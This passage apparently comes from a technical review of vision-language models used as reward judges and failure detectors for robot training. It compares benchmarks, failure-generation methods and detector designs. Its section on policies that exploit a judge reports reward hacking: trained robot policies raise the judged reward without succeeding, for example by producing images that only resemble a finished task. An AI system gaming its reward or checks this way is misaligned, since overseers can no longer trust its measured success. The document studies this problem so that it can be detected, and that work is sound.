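Agents did worse with the uncorrected VLM reward than with no added reward. BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and, together with DEIR, produced the best score in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, however, every version with a VLM reward did worse than the game's own reward alone, so the correction doesn't help in every environment.

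The subtraction might also do little for a robot that holds the toy above the towel instead of placing it. It is based on the assumption that frequent rewards are suspicious, which is reasonable when an agent has many different tasks. But a robot practicing one task should succeed more often over time, so the frequency of the judge's passes can't show whether the robot has learned to place the toy or to hover.

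Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which are long and seldom give a true reward, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. On shorter tasks, some reward for partly correct behavior might help the agent explore.

### Policies that exploit a judge

Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the judge's score without raising true success. Gumbsch and colleagues demonstrated this with the round nut in simulation, where they trained a policy on the untuned judge's verdicts and tracked the true outcome separately. The judged reward rose during training, but the robot never got the nut onto the peg.

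Random errors can't explain that result. If true success stays at zero, the average label is f, so the judged reward can rise only if f rises. The policy must have moved toward situations that the judge mislabeled more often.

The experiment made exploitation unusually easy because the judge gave a verdict at every time step, which let the robot collect the same undeserved reward repeatedly within an attempt. Gumbsch and colleagues usually use a single verdict at the end. They chose more frequent verdicts here to make the effect visible, and they note that querying a VLM so often would be impractical on a real robot.

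*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two such policies, both from simulated robot arms trained with rewards based on the similarity between the camera image and the instruction. In a window-closing task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In a door-opening task, it moved to where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle. Both policies had learned to produce an image that resembles success, much like the robot in OpenAI's 2017 account that put its hand between the object and the camera.

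The similarity score is a cruder judge than a modern VLM that answers questions, and it is computed from one image at a time. A judge that compared the before and after images would have a good chance of noticing that the door was still shut, but it could still miss it, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the shut drawer 5 out of 5.

#### A study without reward hacking

Agents don't always exploit flaws in a reward. For *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents with CLIP-based rewards alone. The agents had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on a simulated phone. True success rose along with the judged reward. A gap between the judged and true rewards persisted, but the researchers observed no reward hacking within their training budget.

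Their strict definition of hacking required true success to fall while the judged reward kept rising. A policy that improved at the task but also learned some failures that looked like successes would not count. A longer run might also have ended differently.

The reward's design probably helped too. The model compared each image with the instruction and with a set of other possible goals, and gave a reward only if the instruction's share of the match exceeded a threshold. An image that resembled every goal a little would therefore get no reward. Each attempt also ended at the first reward, so an agent couldn't collect the same false positive repeatedly, as the robot with the nut could.

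Baumli and colleagues also tested models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on stored recordings, and agents trained with them did better. Together with the nut result, this suggests that a policy can learn from an imperfect judge, but that the judge's usefulness depends on how easily the policy can reach situations the judge mislabels.

### Training on a real robot

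Lee and colleagues tested judges on a real robot arm, where errors have practical consequences. The two tasks were moving the toy monkey onto the towel and pulling out the drawer. They started from a policy that rarely succeeded at either task and trained it with rewards from three sources, which were a person, their own 8-billion-parameter judge, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The training method leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random input to feed it. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so the robot made at least 86 attempts. The table gives success rates over 20 trials for each policy and task.

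| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' judge | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 led to one more success in 20 trials than no training. This was far fewer than the 10 successes with the specialized judge, and chance in the trials alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could explain why the specialized judge led to fewer successes than the person, with 10 compared to 15 on the monkey task and 16 compared to 18 on the drawer task. The trials also don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, and Gumbsch and colleagues cite this work as an example of reporting single training runs.

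The poor result on the monkey may be related to the attempt in which the same model gave full marks to a monkey held above the towel. Lee and colleagues report that such errors occurred during training, and they think the errors help explain the gap to human rewards. But the success rates don't show how the attempts failed. If the trained robot usually ended up holding the monkey above the towel, it had learned from the judge's blind spot. If it failed in many different ways, the rewards may have been too noisy to learn from in so few attempts.

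The experiment also can't isolate the effect of perceptual errors, because the person and the models used different reward scales. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while both models scored progress from 1 to 5. Even correct progress scores can favor a behavior that often nearly succeeds over one that succeeds more often. Suppose behavior A again succeeds 60% of the time, with successes scoring 5 and failures scoring 1, for an average of 3.4. Behavior B succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the monkey touching the towel but still in the gripper, which might earn a 4 under the scoring guidance. Its average would then be 4.1, so a robot trained on these scores would learn B even if the judge perceived everything correctly. A cleaner comparison would have the person use the same five-point scale, or convert the models' scores to success and failure.

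Gumbsch and colleagues avoided this problem in their real-robot test with the pot lid, where every reward was 1 or 0 and the gripper's measured position supplied the correct labels. They trained three policies with each source of reward. After about 100 attempts, policies trained with the tuned judge did about as well as those trained with the correct labels, and their success rate was 20% higher than with the untuned judge. The two judges differed only in their instructions, so the judge's errors must account for much of the difference. The new instruction could have affected both what the judge perceived and what it counted as success, so the comparison doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

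#### Does a more accurate judge train a better robot?

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a strong link between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. They saved versions of a reward model at different stages of its training, measured each version's mean absolute error on recordings it had not trained on, and used each one to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between accuracy and final success was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in success.

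This supports testing judges on recordings before using them for training. But most of the judges in the comparison were versions of a single model, whose errors probably shrank together as it learned. The correlation may be weaker across models with different blind spots, because mean absolute error weights errors that a policy can exploit the same as errors it can't.

Accuracy on real recordings may also not carry over to a simulator. Gumbsch and colleagues used the top-ranked judge from RoboRewardBench to train policies on four simulated tasks, including the round nut, and the policies didn't achieve meaningful success on any of them. Correct rewards produced peak success rates of roughly 60 to 80% on the same tasks, so the tasks were learnable. Possible reasons for the failure include the simulator's unfamiliar look and the judge's partial credit for unfinished attempts.

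## Whether training on failures removes the errors

Published results conflict on whether training a judge on failures keeps it from passing too many of them. Lee et al. and Sudhakar et al. report large gains, but Navasardyan et al. found that all five judges trained to detect failures scored below the general-purpose models they were trained from. Much of the conflict seems to be due to differences in the source of the failures and in how closely each test resembled the training.

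### Where the failures come from

Public robot datasets contain few failures, so researchers often make their own. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | What the judge trains on | What it can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | A successful video with an instruction the robot didn't carry out | Wrong objects and wrong places | Failed grasps |
| Shortened or reversed video | A success that stops early or runs backward | Unfinished or undone work, such as a toy still held above a towel | Jaws that close on nothing |
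| Altered motion | A simulated robot that misses, or never closes its gripper | Failed grasps and small misplacements | The look of real cameras and real contact |
| Real failures | Attempts that a policy or a person got wrong | Any blind spot that the recordings happen to cover | Failures that nobody has recorded |

A relabeled success contains no failed grasp, because the robot in the video handles its object properly throughout. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) made the mismatch between video and instruction harder to notice by choosing new instructions from the same category as the old one, such as rotating a block left instead of right. The judge must then follow the motion, but it still never trains on a gripper that fails to pick up its object.

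Pacaud and colleagues created failures differently for simulated and real recordings. In a simulator, they changed the robot's motion so that the gripper missed the object or stayed open. They couldn't change the motion in a finished real recording, and they considered image-editing models too physically unreliable to fake a failure. Instead, they changed the instruction or replaced the final picture with the first one, so that nothing seemed to have happened. They trained a judge, Guardian, on both sets, but its only examples of missed grasps came from the simulator. In one of their published examples, a real robot fails to grasp a plate and Guardian judges the attempt successful.

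None of these methods deliberately hides an object, so they offer little help with occlusion. Examples of mishandling are also hard to create from clean demonstrations, which seldom contain a collision or a spill.

Training only the later parts of a model can't restore a detail that the vision encoder dropped. Lee, Pacaud, Grislain and their colleagues all trained this way, leaving the encoder unchanged. Sudhakar and colleagues trained the whole model.

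### Gains on familiar ground

Lee and colleagues trained their judges on 45,072 examples, and no task description appeared in both the training and test sets. Training cut the mean absolute error of their 8-billion-parameter judge, RoboReward-8B, by about a quarter, from 0.892 to 0.665. On the RoboArena attempts, where the failures are natural, the error fell by only about 9%, from 0.847 to 0.768.

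They then varied the training data of the 4-billion-parameter version to find out which examples mattered. All three trained versions in this table learned from RoboArena attempts and successful demonstrations.

| Training of the 4B judge | MAE, all datasets | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| No manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
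| With new instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the manufactured failures made the judge worse overall than its base model, although it still helped on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena covers too few robots and situations to teach a general judge. That explanation is reasonable, but the rest of the benchmark consists largely of successes and of failures manufactured by the same two methods. The ablation may therefore partly measure whether the judge has trained on the kinds of failure in the benchmark.

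Sudhakar and colleagues collected failures closer to those a judge evaluates in use. They ran a policy several times from the same arrangement of objects, which gave them matched success-failure pairs like those in their test. Starting from the same arrangement makes it harder for the judge to rely on differences in scene layout.

The judge, called a critic, chose the frame closer to the goal in 93.6% of simulated pairs and 90.0% of real ones. The real attempts came from two or three policies per task, so that result doesn't depend on the habits of a single policy. A critic trained only on successes reached 88.6% in simulation, but on pairs of a success and a failure, its accuracy was 26% lower than that of the critic also trained on failures. If that means 26 percentage points, and accuracy on the other pairs was unaffected, the overall difference of 5 points implies that success-failure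 pairs make up only about a fifth of the test (5/26). Training on failures would therefore help much more on those pairs than the overall average suggests.

The skill transferred only in part. The critic averaged 74.0% on six simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 59.1% for ProgressLM, the next best method. But on opening a double door it scored 65.5%, and both rival methods did better.

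#### Using the critic to choose actions

Sudhakar and colleagues also used the critic while a robot was working:

1. The policy proposes 100 short sequences of movements, and software keeps five that differ from one another.
2. A video model predicts the scene at the end of each sequence.
3. The critic compares the five predicted scenes in pairs, and the robot carries out the first part of the sequence whose scene wins most often.

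The process repeats until the robot finishes or runs out of time. The table gives results for the three real tasks that have a success rate.

| Task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Pick up a Lego block | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Put a Lego block in a bowl | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The average gain is about 11 percentage points. Over all 150 trials, successes rose from 40 to 56, which is close to the largest difference that chance could plausibly produce. A critic trained without failures had 12 and 6 successes on the two Lego tasks, almost the same as the policy alone. This fits the claim that failures matter, but the gaps are only four and two trials. People deliberately demonstrated the failures for these tasks, so the critic wasn't learning from the policy's own mistakes.

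In simulation, the critic raised the average success rate on 18 tasks from 43.6% to 49.5%. The gains came mostly from tasks with doors, buttons and levers. Success rates fell on four of the five pick-and-place tasks, and the average for all five fell from about 65% to 60%. Perhaps the critic still misjudges grasps and placements, or perhaps choosing five very different sequences means that unusual movements replace some ordinary ones that would have worked. A faulty video model can't be responsible, because the simulator supplied the actual end of each sequence. On the real robot, the video model was also a problem, because it sometimes showed the gripper holding a Lego block that the real gripper then failed to grasp.

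### Losses on unfamiliar ground

Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether specialized training helped by giving each trained judge and its base model the same prompt and recordings. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the 13 sources that contain both outcomes.

| Judge | Base model | After training on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.675 | 0.619 |
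| ViFailback-8B | 0.675 | 0.587 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.555 | 0.514 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.506 | 0.503 |

The first and last rows are effectively ties. FailSense, a judge from Grislain and colleagues, started at chance level and stayed there. The other three drops are probably too large to be luck, because each average covers more than 2,000 attempts.

RoboFAC's published accuracy of 0.806 seems to contradict its score here, but the difference comes from the mix of outcomes. With the shares of failures and successes in the published test and the judge's error rates on FailBench's sample, its accuracy would be:

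(960/1204) × (30/30) + (244/1204) × (2/30) = 0.811

So the judge behaves much the same in both tests. ViFailback's published test is even more imbalanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes, so a judge that always answers "failure" would score 0.890.

Guardian's near tie with its base model depends on two sources that Pacaud and colleagues created, on which Guardian did far better. Without them, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model 0.639. About half of that gap comes from the bin recordings, which contain only 13 successes.

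Navasardyan and colleagues call those two sources Guardian's "home subsets", but only one resembles its training data. The other, UR5-Fail, shows natural failures by a policy on a robot that Guardian had never trained on. Guardian scored 0.742 on UR5-Fail, and its base model scored 0.578. Training on manufactured failures can therefore improve a model's judgment of real ones.

Training on failures also helped when Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to tell a real robot when to retry or change its plan. The robot succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary trials without a judge, 28 with the untrained base model as judge, and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the figures were 9, 25 and 38. Guardian also checked the robot's plans before the robot moved, so better detection of failed actions may explain only part of the gain.

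### Three explanations for the losses

#### The judge recognizes how a failure was made

A judge can learn to detect how a failure example was made instead of the failure itself. If an attempt's first and last pictures are identical because somebody copied one over the other, the judge can reject it without knowing anything about robots. Guardian's largest gain, from the base model's 0.560 to 0.850, fits this explanation. It came on the real recordings that Pacaud and colleagues had relabeled or altered in this way.

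RoboReward-8B's result doesn't fit this explanation so well. On FailBench's sample of RoboReward's own benchmark, where many failures were produced by the same methods as those in its training data, the model only tied with its base model at 0.710. It should have done better there if it had learned to recognize those methods. The explanation also can't account for Guardian's gain on UR5-Fail.

#### The training data is too narrow

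Pacaud and colleagues tested this by training the same model on simulated failures, real-robot failures or both. The table shows its accuracy on three collections it wasn't trained on. Where a collection tests both checking plans and checking actions, the figure is the average of the two.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
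| Simulated only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on one data source sometimes made the model worse than it was before training, while training on two improved it in every case. The combined data also contained more examples, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Grislain and colleagues trained FailSense only on simulated videos with wrong instructions. They report that it then detected 89% of failures in another simulator, most of them control errors such as failed grasps, although its training videos contained no such errors. But the test included no successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

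In their test on real videos, which had equal numbers of successes and failures, the same judge caught 83 to 92% of the failures but recognized only about 30% of the successes, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Part of the 89% may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "failure" in unfamiliar surroundings. Further training on real videos raised the judge's accuracy from 56–62% to 71–74%, about the same as that of a larger model without such training.

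Narrow training data is a weaker explanation for RoboReward-8B's decline, because the model trained on many kinds of robots. But it trained only on real-world videos, and one of its largest declines was on simulated recordings.

#### The question or the input has changed

RoboReward-8B learned to give a score from 1 to 5, but FailBench requires a yes or no answer. Navasardyan and colleagues don't explain how they converted scores into answers, and the conversion could matter a lot. Suppose a test has equal numbers of successes that deserve a 5 and failures that deserve a 2. Judge A gives the successes a 5 and the failures a 4, while Judge B gives the successes a 4 and the failures a 2. If only a 5 counts as a yes, Judge A is right every time and Judge B half the time, but if a 4 also counts, their results are reversed.

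| | MAE | Balanced accuracy if only 5 passes | Balanced accuracy if 4 or 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Training could turn Judge A into Judge B, which has half the error but gives much worse verdicts. A different cut-off would fix those verdicts. RoboReward-8B's cut-off may well be too strict, since by the earlier estimate the model rejects 63% of FailBench's successes and passes 19% of its failures.

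The form of Guardian's input also varied. Guardian trained on pictures taken before and after a single action. Two of the three sources where it gained the most supply such pictures. The third, RoboFAC's staged mistakes, supplies video, as do all the remaining sources. Pacaud and colleagues report 86% accuracy for Guardian on single actions from RoboFail, but in FailBench it caught only 9 of the 30 failures from the same collection. The two tests don't use the same set of examples, but the large gap suggests that the form of the input matters.

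Navasardyan and colleagues argue that the prompt can't explain the drops, because each judge and its base model received the same one. But the same prompt can suit a general-purpose model better than it suits a judge trained to answer a different question. The comparison therefore shows that the trained judges do worse with this prompt, but not that they became worse at perceiving failures.

No single explanation covers all five judges. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B mainly learned to give a fixed answer, Guardian's results seem to depend partly on the kind of input, and RoboReward-8B's cut-off may be in the wrong place. The critic from Sudhakar and colleagues avoided most of these problems because its main test used the same tasks and question as its training. FailBench tests judges without this match, but a developer with one robot and a fixed set of tasks can arrange it.

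#### Two newer judges

ROBOMETER, the reward model from Liang and colleagues, learns from failures without needing a score for each one. In training, it compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and learns to rank the success higher. It also trains on wrong instructions and on videos that run partly backward. It outputs progress and success separately, so neither has to be converted into the other.

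Liang and colleagues tested how well it ranks attempts in unfamiliar scenes, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

ROBOMETER scored 0.55 when trained on the data that Lee and colleagues had used, compared with 0.47 for RoboReward-8B and 0.50 for the 4B version. It scored 0.64 when trained on its own collection of more than a million recordings, which means it put 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The comparison with RoboReward suggests that the training method matters as well as the data. The comparison between ROBOMETER's two training sets doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the number and variety of recordings also changed. Neither comparison includes the untrained base model, and FailBench doesn't test ROBOMETER as a judge.

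The results for RoboJev, the judge from Chen's preprint, don't settle the question either. Its slight lead on the low-cost arms it had trained on fits the narrow-data explanation but is within the margin of error. Comparing RoboJev with other companies' models also can't show how much it gained from its own training.

In a better test, researchers would train some copies of a model on manufactured failures and others on the same number of natural ones, and leave one copy unchanged. They would ask every copy the same question about examples from sources that none had trained on, and score the answers with a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off.

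### More failures, uncertainty or rules

Tian and colleagues argue for collecting more recordings of failures. The results so far support this if the recordings are varied and include the kinds of failure the judge will encounter. Even a large number of relabeled successes wouldn't meet that condition, because none of them would show a failed grasp.

Another approach is to estimate when something is wrong without training on failures. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a group of detectors that monitor the policy's internal signals, and most of them calibrate on successful attempts alone. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets the alarm threshold from how unusual known successes look. With n successes in order from least to most unusual, and an acceptable false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position:

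k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successes and a 5% rate, k is 95. A new success under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch, and it can fail if conditions change. Clutter, new lighting and unfamiliar objects reduce the accuracy of some of these detectors.

A VLM judge could similarly send its low-confidence cases to a person. Like a stricter threshold, this would miss high-confidence errors, such as Gemma's report of an apple in an empty bowl.

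Rules that software can check would avoid relying on the judge's guesses. For the drawer task, a rule could require the front panel to have moved at least ten centimeters. Simulators already determine success this way, but a real robot setup needs a way to measure the drawer's movement, and somebody has to write a rule for every task. Pacaud and colleagues point out that early rule-based detectors performed poorly on tasks outside their predefined structure.

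A VLM could check the rule from the video instead, but its blind spots would then affect the check. In the prompt experiment by Tian and colleagues, a written list of common failures hardly improved GPT-5's rankings, and they take this as a reason to prefer recordings to descriptions. That criticism doesn't apply to a measured rule, because no model has to connect the words with the picture. But developers who choose rules or uncertainty estimates still need some recorded failures, because they can't measure how many failures a detector misses from successes alone.
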